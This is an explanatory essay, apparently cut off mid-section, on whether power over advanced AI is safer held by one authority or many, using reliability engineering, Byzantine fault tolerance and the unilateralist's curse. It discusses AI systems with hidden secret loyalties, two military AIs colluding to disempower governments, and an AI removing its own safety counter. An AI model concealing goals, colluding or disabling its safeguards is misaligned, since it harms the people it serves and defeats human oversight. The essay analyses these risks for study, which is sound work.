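# Is power safer in one hand or many? Single points of failure, corruption and accountability

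## What unipolar and multipolar mean, and what counts as a failure

Whoever controls certain technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could dominate everyone else or ruin the world by accident. Many researchers expect this to be even more true of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a sufficiently capable system could design weapons, break into computers and command an army. People who study how to govern such technologies disagree about who should control them. A single authority could forbid dangerous acts and stop rivals from racing one another, but if it went wrong there might be nobody left to correct it. Many separate powers could watch and restrain each other, but each could also do great harm. A third view is that the number of powers matters less than how many people must agree before anyone can take a drastic step.

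This debate is much older than computers. Its current terms come partly from the study of international relations and partly from philosophical work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Roughly, then, the world is *unipolar* if its strongest agent (a state, a firm, an AI, or some tightly joined group) can get its way even when everybody else opposes it. It is *multipolar* if several agents hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. Scholars of international relations often use "unipolar" more loosely, for a world in which one state is much stronger than any other. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the stricter sense, because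 a power that others can jointly stop can still be corrected.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called the most complete form of unipolar order a *singleton*, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, because the colonies would answer to no higher authority.

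A singleton does not have to be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where many people pursue their own ends, and says a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives might decide its policy. A machine singleton might be barely noticeable in daily life and only guarantee security in the background. Bostrom also counts a world with no ruler as a singleton if all its advanced cultures come to share the same basic values, because those values and the people who hold them would together amount to one agency.

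"Unipolar" and "singleton" overlap in meaning but are not quite the same. If a company could overrule every government for six months and then lost its lead, the world would have been unipolar for those six months, but the company would never have been a singleton, because it could not suppress challengers.

### At what level to count

"Multipolar" can describe anything from two rivals to billions of people, each with a capable AI of their own. A handful of firms with similar systems falls in between. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. India, Japan, the Gulf states and other middle powers hope to add more poles by gaining an edge in chips, energy or talent.

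At that far end, we need to distinguish using a system from controlling it. A billion people may rely on a system, but its maker still holds the power if it can alter the system or switch it off. Segal notes that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

The answer also depends on whether one counts powers among states or within them. A world of some two hundred states is multipolar even if each has a single ruler whom nobody at home can restrain. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1% of it, yet almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. A democratic world republic would be the reverse case, with one power at the top and many below.

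AI is multipolar at some levels and close to unipolar at others. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the market for AI chips, by value, in the first quarter of 2026. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. Several powerful developers make AI models, however, so whether AI counts as multipolar depends on the level.

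It is also unclear which level stands above the others. A government can make laws for the firms in its territory, but the firms have the money and the expertise. Segal compares about $3.3 billion in US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion in private American investment in AI in 2024, and treats it as an open question whether firms or the state should govern AI.

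### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

A few American firms build the most capable systems, and on public evidence none leads by much. In June, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. On the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, the best models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156 that spring, with overlapping margins of error. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The leading ones are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier; the best American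 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These comparisons exclude unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these, a version of the company's model Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

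How far China trails the US in AI depends a lot on the measure. Stanford University estimated in April that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart (Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap can be much wider for particular skills. In a British and American test of cyberattack ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, July 2026). For a question about catastrophe, a dangerous skill like this one probably matters more than an overall average, and power in that skill was more concentrated than the general indexes suggest.

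Unreleased models add further uncertainty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public systems to widen. Both could be right, because one of many capable builders could still have a best system that nobody outside it has measured.

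### Five ways to fail

Here, a failure is something that turns power towards catastrophe, even if catastrophe doesn't follow. A vicious ruler of a small country is a failure, and a terrible one for the people who live there, but the rest of the world goes on. The catastrophes considered here are extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the kind of disempowerment that Stead and Hobbs call extreme, in which a few actors strip most people of power and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This last feature is usually called *lock-in*, which means that those who live under a state of affairs can no longer change it.

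The holder of power may have *bad aims from the start*. A human example is a tyrant who seeks power in order to persecute people. With AI, the usual worry is that a system won't be *aligned*, meaning it won't pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Training could give a system some other goal even if everyone involved meant well.

*Corruption* comes later, when a holder of power who began with decent aims loses them, perhaps because power changes people or because flatterers and rivals surround them. An institution can also become corrupt without any one person changing, if those who rise to its top offices care about different things than its founders did.

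In a case of *error*, the authority's aims stay good but its judgement is wrong. Bostrom mentions a state that adopts a ruinous economic system. Another example would be an authority that approved a lethal technology, believing it was safe. Because the aims are good, no test of character would catch the error.

*Capture* means that someone else takes over the power. Stead and Hobbs list several routes: an attacker hacks the AI systems, someone assigns them particular loyalties, or someone seizes control of them by policy, force or coercion. The least familiar route is the planted loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its official users but really serves whoever tampered with its training. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, and argues that secret loyalties could be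 very hard to detect. The person responsible may well work inside the organisation, even as its chief executive, but this is still capture because the power now serves somebody with no right to it. To a government that buys such a system, it looks much like an AI that had bad aims from the start, though in this case a person chose the aims and stands to gain from them.

Finally, the powers may *ruin the world through their interaction* although none of them has failed. The standard example is an arms race between two states that would each prefer that both went slowly. Neither can be sure of the other, so both hurry and skimp on precautions, though neither is wicked, captive or mistaken about its own position. War can start in a similar way. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a balance of power that swings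 wildly towards whichever nation gets superintelligence first, which gives the other a reason to fight before the swing is complete.

Several failures at once can look like a failure of interaction. Cotra considers a case in which one AI runs the American military, another runs the Chinese military, and the two cooperate to disempower both governments. The AIs do interact, but each had bad aims to begin with, so the case counts as two failures at once.

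A lone holder of power can have bad aims, become corrupt, make errors or be captured, and so can any one of several holders. Ruin caused by the interaction between powers requires at least two powers at the top. The members of a singleton could still race or fight among themselves, but the singleton could by definition stop them. If it let them destroy the world, the fault would lie in its own aims or judgement.

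The categories matter because a safeguard against one can be useless against another. Choosing the first leader carefully does not stop someone else from stealing power, and security against theft does not keep a well-meaning leader from making mistakes.

### Accountability

Whether a failure becomes a catastrophe depends partly on whether anyone can correct the holder of power. *Accountability* means that others, such as an electorate, a court, a board of directors or a rival, can see what the holder does, judge it, and penalize or remove the holder. Some have only part of this ability. A journalist can often see and judge what the holder does but not penalize or remove the holder, and an army that can depose a president may have little ability to see or judge what the president does.

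Overseeing frontier AI firms requires both access to their models and the ability to judge them. Outsiders can examine a public model but cannot see much of an unreleased one. This is one reason Cotra would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally, with a third party verifying that they comply. Segal observes that the leading firms understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a regulator with full access might still miss the danger.

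Governments can certainly punish companies that hold power. After the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time. Segal sees the designation as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. If Segal is right, the case shows that a government can have the power to punish a company without much assurance that the punishment reflects a fair judgement of what the company did.

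The number of powers does not by itself determine whether any of them is accountable. A world republic with open records and real elections could satisfy all three conditions and still be a singleton, because voters could remove its officeholders without ending the republic. A world of a hundred dictatorships would be multipolar, but its rulers might answer to nobody at home.

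## How many failures it takes to break each arrangement

To judge how safe the world is, we need to know both how many powers it has and how many of them must fail before catastrophe follows. Engineers face the same problem when they decide how many pumps or computers a plant needs, and people on every side of the debate about power can use the engineers' formulas.

Suppose that every holder of power has the same chance, *p*, of failing within some period, and that the failures are *independent*, meaning that one holder's failure doesn't change another's chance of failing. With a single holder, the chance of catastrophe is *p*. With *n* holders, it also depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe.

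If all *n* holders must fail to cause a disaster, because any one that stays decent can stop the rest, their chances of failing multiply and the risk is *p*ⁿ. Engineers call this a parallel system, such as an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. One failure may instead be enough, as it would be if each of several states kept a virus that could kill most of humanity. The world then survives only if every holder behaves, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers call this a series system.

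A *k-of-n* rule lies between these extremes, with catastrophe occurring only if at least *k* of the *n* holders fail. For example, in a five-member council that decides by majority vote, it takes three bad members to carry a bad decision. The chance that exactly *i* holders fail is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* holders out of *n*. The risk is the sum of these chances from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

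| What causes catastrophe | Risk | With *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder fails | *p* | 10% |
| All *n* holders fail | *p*ⁿ | 0.001% for five holders |
| At least *k* of *n* holders fail | Sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ from *i* = *k* to *n* | 0.86% for three of five |
| Any one of *n* holders fails | 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ | 41% for five holders |

Five holders are therefore ten thousand times safer than one if all of them must fail, and four times as dangerous if any one failure is enough, even though each holder is as trustworthy as before. Spreading power helps against some threats and makes others worse, so much of the debate is about whether a given threat requires every holder to fail or only one.

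Small changes in the rule matter too. If two failures out of five are enough to break the arrangement, the risk is 8.1%, hardly better than with a single holder. Adding a sixth holder while two failures still suffice raises the risk to 11.4%, which is worse than with a single holder.

### Two threats at once

Most powers pose threats of both kinds. Suppose there are n powers, each with a 10% chance of turning tyrannical and a 1% chance of destroying the world by itself, for example with an engineered disease. Tyranny ruins the world only if all n turn tyrannical. If all these events are independent, the world escapes tyranny with probability 1 − 0.1ⁿ and destruction with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.1ⁿ).

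With one power, the total risk is 10.9%. A second power lowers it to about 3.0%, because the risk of universal tyranny falls from 10% to 1% while the risk of destruction rises by only about one percentage point. A third power removes most of the remaining tyranny risk but adds slightly more destruction risk than that, so the total rises to 3.1%. With five powers it is 4.9%, nearly all of it from destruction. With twelve or more, the total risk is higher than with one.

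These inputs are only illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. The best number of powers moves when they change:

| Chance that a power turns tyrannical | Chance that it destroys the world alone | Risk with one power | Best number of powers | Risk at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 2 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1% | 50.5% | 6 | 7.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 1 | 19% |

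If *p* is the chance of tyranny, adding a second power lowers the total risk only when each power's chance of destroying the world is below *p*/(1 + *p*). For a 10% chance of tyranny, that limit is about 9.1%. Above that limit, no larger number of powers is safer than one. People who agree on this formula can still disagree completely about policy. Someone who thinks that most rulers go bad and that few weapons are capable of ending the world will want several powers, while someone who mainly fears a lone actor with a virus will want very few.

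The example assumes that one decent power can hold off any number of tyrants. If a majority of tyrants were enough to cause ruin, the risk with five powers would be 5.7% instead of 4.9%. It also assumes that *p* stays the same however many powers there are, although rivals might make each other more careful or more reckless.

Multiplying the chances of escaping the two threats is a further simplification because it treats them as independent, and a tyrant may be more willing than other rulers to use a doomsday weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, distinguishes the loss of biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency. It does not assume that these three losses are independent, so it does not multiply their probabilities to get a total.

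### Failures with a shared cause

The 0.001% risk for five holders depends heavily on their failing independently. In a *common-cause failure*, a single event or shared flaw makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. In a lecture, the engineer Enrico Zio (2025) gave the example of a system whose components each have a 0.2 chance of failing. If fifteen of them work in parallel and fail independently, the chance that all fifteen fail is about 3 in 100 billion. But if they all draw on one power supply, and it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the risk is about 300,000 times higher.

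Nuclear engineers have worried for decades that the backup systems a reactor's safety depends on might all fail at once. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has concluded from operating experience and risk studies that common causes are a significant reason safety systems become unavailable.

The simplest way to include common-cause failures is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is perhaps the approach industry uses most, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. In this model, a fraction β of each part's failures affect every part at once, and the rest affect that part alone.

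If five holders each fail with chance 0.1 and β is 0.1, there is a 1% chance of a shock that brings down all five, and each holder also has a 9% chance of failing separately. The chance of all five failing separately is 0.09⁵, or about 0.0006%. The total risk is therefore about 1%, a thousand times the 0.001% it would be if all failures were independent. Adding more holders would barely change it, because the same shock would bring them down too.

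A tenth is at the high end of what engineers assume for equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in an international safety standard that gives values of β from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the device and the precautions. Even at 0.5%, the risk for the five holders would be about 0.05%, fifty times what it would be if their failures were independent.

Shared causes matter less when fewer failures are enough for catastrophe. When β is 0.1, the risk that at least three of the five holders fail rises from 0.86% to about 1.6%. The risk that at least one fails drops from 41% to about 38%, because clustered failures leave more periods with none. If every failure were shared, the risk would be 10% under every rule, the same as with a single holder.

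Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of such a failure from the *coupling factor*, the shared feature that exposes several parts to it, such as a common design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. If five armies all ran the same AI model, for example, anyone who had planted a secret loyalty in the model could capture all five at once. Engineers weaken the coupling by keeping parts separate and building them differently. How far real holders of power differ in this way is an empirical question.

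The beta-factor model may exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every part. The figures for US nuclear plants in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) add up to 405 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020, of which only 69 were complete failures. Nuclear risk analysts now mostly use more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, which gives each number of simultaneous failures its own probability. The difference could matter a lot for powers that can restrain one another, because if a shock left only one of five standing, that one might be enough.

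### Holders who lie

A failed pump usually just stops, but a failed holder of power may deceive the others by telling each of them something different. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many honest parties it takes to cope with this. The paper uses a story about generals to describe how to keep a computer system working when a faulty processor sends conflicting information to different parts of it.

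Several generals, some of them traitors, have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Voting works only if all the loyal generals count the same votes, and a traitor can prevent this by telling one general "attack" and another "retreat".

The problem therefore reduces to whether one general, the commander, can reliably send an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

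Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander, or a treacherous commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which is true. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

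Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two honest versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

More generally, it takes 3*f* + 1 parties to tolerate *f* that may lie. Lamport and colleagues first showed that three generals cannot cope with one traitor, then used that result to prove that fewer than 3*f* + 1 cannot cope with *f*. If a smaller group could, three generals could use its method to cope with one traitor, with each general playing the parts of up to *f* members of the group.

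Five holders who deal with each other privately can therefore be sure of coping with only one liar, and it takes seven to cope with two. If everyone could see every vote, a majority of five could withstand two bad members. If each holder has a 10% chance of failing, five holders have an 8.1% chance of including at least two bad members, which is too many for the private arrangement, and a 0.86% chance of including at least three, which is too many for the visible vote. Adding holders to the private arrangement reduces the chance of having too many liars slowly, to 2.6% with seven holders and 1.3% with ten.

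Signatures make the problem much easier. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and anyone can check it, the lieutenants can expose a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues describe a procedure that then works for any number of traitors. This suggests that powers could need fewer honest parties if they made public commitments that others could verify. However, the procedure secures only agreement, so if a faulty radar sends a meaningless reading, all the processors will use it.

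### Honest mistakes

Several well-meaning powers can also cause harm without lies or tyranny. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the whole world. The more agents can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will badly overestimate the value of acting. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

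In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents estimates it with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, an agent wrongly judges it positive with chance *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. The chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is also the formula for the chance that a series system fails.

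If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. No agent in the model is selfish or biased towards acting.

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the unilateralist's curse. Many people could have brought them, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

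The same problem arises in reverse when each agent can block an initiative. A *veto holder* is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop an act, such as any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. With more veto holders, it becomes likelier that one of them will underestimate a good proposal and stop it. For five agents with the errors described above, the model gives these chances:

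| Who must agree before the group acts | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| At least three of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring everyone's consent protects well against a disastrous act, but it also blocks many good ones. That trade-off may be a good one if the act is irreversible and delay does little harm, but it is worse if the proposal is itself a defence against another catastrophe.

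Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to lift the curse. Agents can share their information, though they may still disagree. They can also require a higher estimate of the idea's value before they act, because an agent about to act alone should realise that the others judged the idea less favourably. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, instead of zero.

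Another option is to defer to an existing law, a vote or an arbitrary person, such as the tallest member of the group. Letting the tallest decide removes the bias that comes from the group's size, but it leaves everyone exposed to one person's mistakes, as giving one person all the power would. Majority voting does better and comes close to the best possible result in the model. A similar approach has worked in practice. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

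Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, might have stayed silent if they had deferred to their colleagues. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends this view. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse happened to offset that hostility. The good record of past mavericks is weak evidence about the catastrophes discussed here, because none of their mistakes was big enough to end civilisation.

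Another essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse doesn't afflict every group of agents, because agents who know how fallible they are will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues accept this for ideally rational agents but doubt that humans can do the necessary calculations.

### Time and repair

The figures so far cover a single period, but small risks add up over time. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of one within a thousand years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep the risk over a thousand years below 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.001%.

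This assumes that the yearly risk is constant. According to the reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, most equipment fails at a roughly constant rate for most of its life, but a new world order might never have such a stable period. Its risk of failure could be highest at the start and fall as people learned from mistakes, or it could rise as the founders died.

Repair can make a bigger difference than extra holders. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of failing each year. A lone holder then has a 63% chance of failing within a century. Without repair, the chance that every holder fails within the century is 40% with two holders and 10% with five. Now suppose that if one of two holders fails, the other can restore it by the end of the year. Catastrophe then requires both to fail in the same year. The chance of that over the century is about 1%, roughly a tenth of the risk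 with five holders and no repair.

A failed part can be repaired only if something outside it survives and is strong enough to act. When power has a single holder, only its own courts, voters or officials could do this. If they really can remove a bad leader, the arrangement has more than one part, even though it has only one authority at the top.

Repair is also impossible once one power has destroyed the world. If each power has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the risk over a century is about 10% with one power and 39% with five, however well the five correct one another's lesser failures.

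Somebody also has to notice a failure before anyone can repair it. For two backup devices whose failures stay hidden until the next test, Rausand and Lundteigen put the average chance that neither works when needed at about [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2, if failures are rare. Here λ is the rate of hidden failures, τ is the time between tests, and β is the fraction of failures that disable both devices at once. Testing twice as often cuts the risk from separate failures to a quarter, but only halves the risk from shared ones.

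The formula assumes that every test is perfect. If the tests cannot detect a secret loyalty in an AI system, running them more often will not reveal it any sooner.

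## The case for a single guardian

People who want a single authority over dangerous technology are mostly worried about threats where one failure is enough to cause disaster, because each additional power adds to the risk. They would prefer one guardian that could stop everyone else, but they disagree about whether it should be an AI, a world government or a few people in control of an AI.

### The Sysop

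*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes one of the earliest detailed versions of the single-guardian idea, the Sysop Scenario. A *sysop*, or system operator, runs a shared computer system. Yudkowsky expected that the first AI to surpass humans would soon be able to reshape the world. If it was "Friendly", meaning that it acted for people's benefit, he thought it would probably become a single operating system for the whole solar system.

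Yudkowsky came to this view by considering the alternative. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, most people live as software in self-governing communities called polises, all at peace with one another. He saw no reason why the peace would last. If each new superintelligence founds its own polis, most may be good, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor. If weapons can beat defences, that one aggressor is enough to end the peace. If defences beat weapons, the rulers of a polis could create and torture trillions of conscious beings, and nobody outside could stop them.

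The Sysop would prevent both and otherwise leave people alone. Someone who disliked interference might never notice it until he tried to build a laser aimed at another person's house. The attempt would fail, like an illegal operation on a computer. Yudkowsky imagined that the Sysop would let everyone choose between staying on Earth and becoming software, with an equal share of the solar system. He admitted that such pictures might be completely wrong.

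Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that so much power would corrupt the Sysop. He argued that humans tend to abuse power because evolution favoured this behaviour, and that an AI would not have the same history. He also said that his conclusion depended strictly on humans being the only minds that power corrupts. That premise looks less safe than it did in 2001, because developers now train the leading models on vast amounts of human writing.

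Yudkowsky wanted the AI to decide whether to adopt the Sysop Scenario by predicting the consequences, rather than have programmers build it in. If the AI found that nobody could be trusted with so much power, or that relying on a single system was too dangerous, it would set up several independent civilisations instead. The AI would therefore judge its own trustworthiness, and one with a hidden flaw might well approve itself.

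He later distanced himself from this early work, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as if somebody else of the same name had written it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he still hoped for a superintelligence that would give the world better rules, fade into the background and vanish once nobody needed it. But he thought that researchers would by default build an AI with the wrong values, which would then become permanent. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a pseudonymous blog post, traces Yudkowsky's path from proposing the Sysop to calling for a global ban on superintelligence. Its author recalls hearing him make the proposal to an audience of five in about 2001. A global ban would also need an authority able to enforce it everywhere, so he seems to have changed his mind more about the machine than about the need for some kind of guardian.

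### Must a guardian be right the first time?

A guardian that nobody can overrule seems to need the right aims from the start, because nobody could fix them later. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed building the correction into the guardian. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. The programmers would not choose its values, and would have no more say than anyone else. The AI would start with a rough procedure for working out people's wishes, then use that to work out which procedure people would prefer. If they would prefer no such AI, it would replace itself with something else or shut down.

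With this design, the programmers could be wrong about morality at first, but the shutdown and their procedure for learning what people want would still have to work. Yudkowsky conceded that the technical problem might be too hard, and in 2008 he wrote that a single misstep could be fatal.

In his 2001 work, he suggested a counter that would halt an AI's self-improvement after 50,000 changes that no programmer had checked, and shut the AI down if it reached 51,000. A young AI might accept this, but one that understood its own code could notice the counter and remove it. He wrote that beyond a certain point, a safeguard works only if the AI agrees with it.

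However, the objection is much weaker if one failure anywhere is enough to ruin the world. Many powers would then all have to be right the first time, which is less likely than a single, equally reliable guardian being right. The objection still holds for threats that one decent power could stop, because several powers have several chances to get it right.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different problem in reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He wrote that many people would not want even a well-meaning AI to control them, and would see an attempt to build one as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to be fair to everyone's wishes, and that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. This may defend his motives, but rival powers might still attack the project because they could not be sure what its builders intended.

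### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom's case for a singleton, human or machine, is that some problems may be impossible to solve while many independent agencies share power at the top. In such cases, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each one gains by going ahead.

Arms races are the most familiar example. They are expensive even if no war follows, and future weapons could cause human extinction. A singleton could forbid the weapons and make sure nobody built them in secret. Bostrom also mentions a possible race to colonise space. A model by Hanson predicts that such a race would use up a large share of the resources the colonists were competing for.

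Another of Bostrom's examples is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or even one person might be the first to get superintelligence, and use it to seize enormous resources or harm everyone else. The winner might well become a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton formed *before* the breakthrough could share the benefits more fairly, which is a reason to choose a guardian early.

The least familiar advantage is control over evolution. Competition favours whatever spreads fastest, which may not be anything that people value. In his discussion of the Sysop, Yudkowsky gives the example of software minds that might copy themselves so fast that they all end up in poverty. He suggests requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it enough computing power to live on. Without an authority to enforce this rule, those who ignored it could soon outnumber those who followed it. Bostrom says that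 a singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

These arguments don't show that a singleton would be good. Bostrom says it could be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one would make a whole civilisation go bad. Creating one by force could also be dangerous if its opponents were strong. But he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. If he is right, the practical question is what kind of singleton it will be.

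### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later argued more fully, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), that some technologies could make a powerful world authority necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck rather than care, and notes that people cannot un-invent a technology.

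Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have kept quiet, but others would have had the same idea. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban without giving away the secret, and scientists in other countries would have carried on. Once the method was public, no government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation.

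The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
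- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A technology could therefore count as a black ball without threatening extinction or permanent collapse. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

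He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
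| 2b | Very many people gain by doing slight harm, and the harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance, often with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody notices in time | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | More caution, without any guarantee |

The type-1 risk is the reason for preventive policing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and the threat of punishment would not deter them. Dissuading half of them would still leave 4,000. Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut the type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, and some technologies would need only one such user to cause a catastrophe. States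 would therefore have to catch these people while they were still preparing.

To show what this might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person a year, watching everybody on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output.

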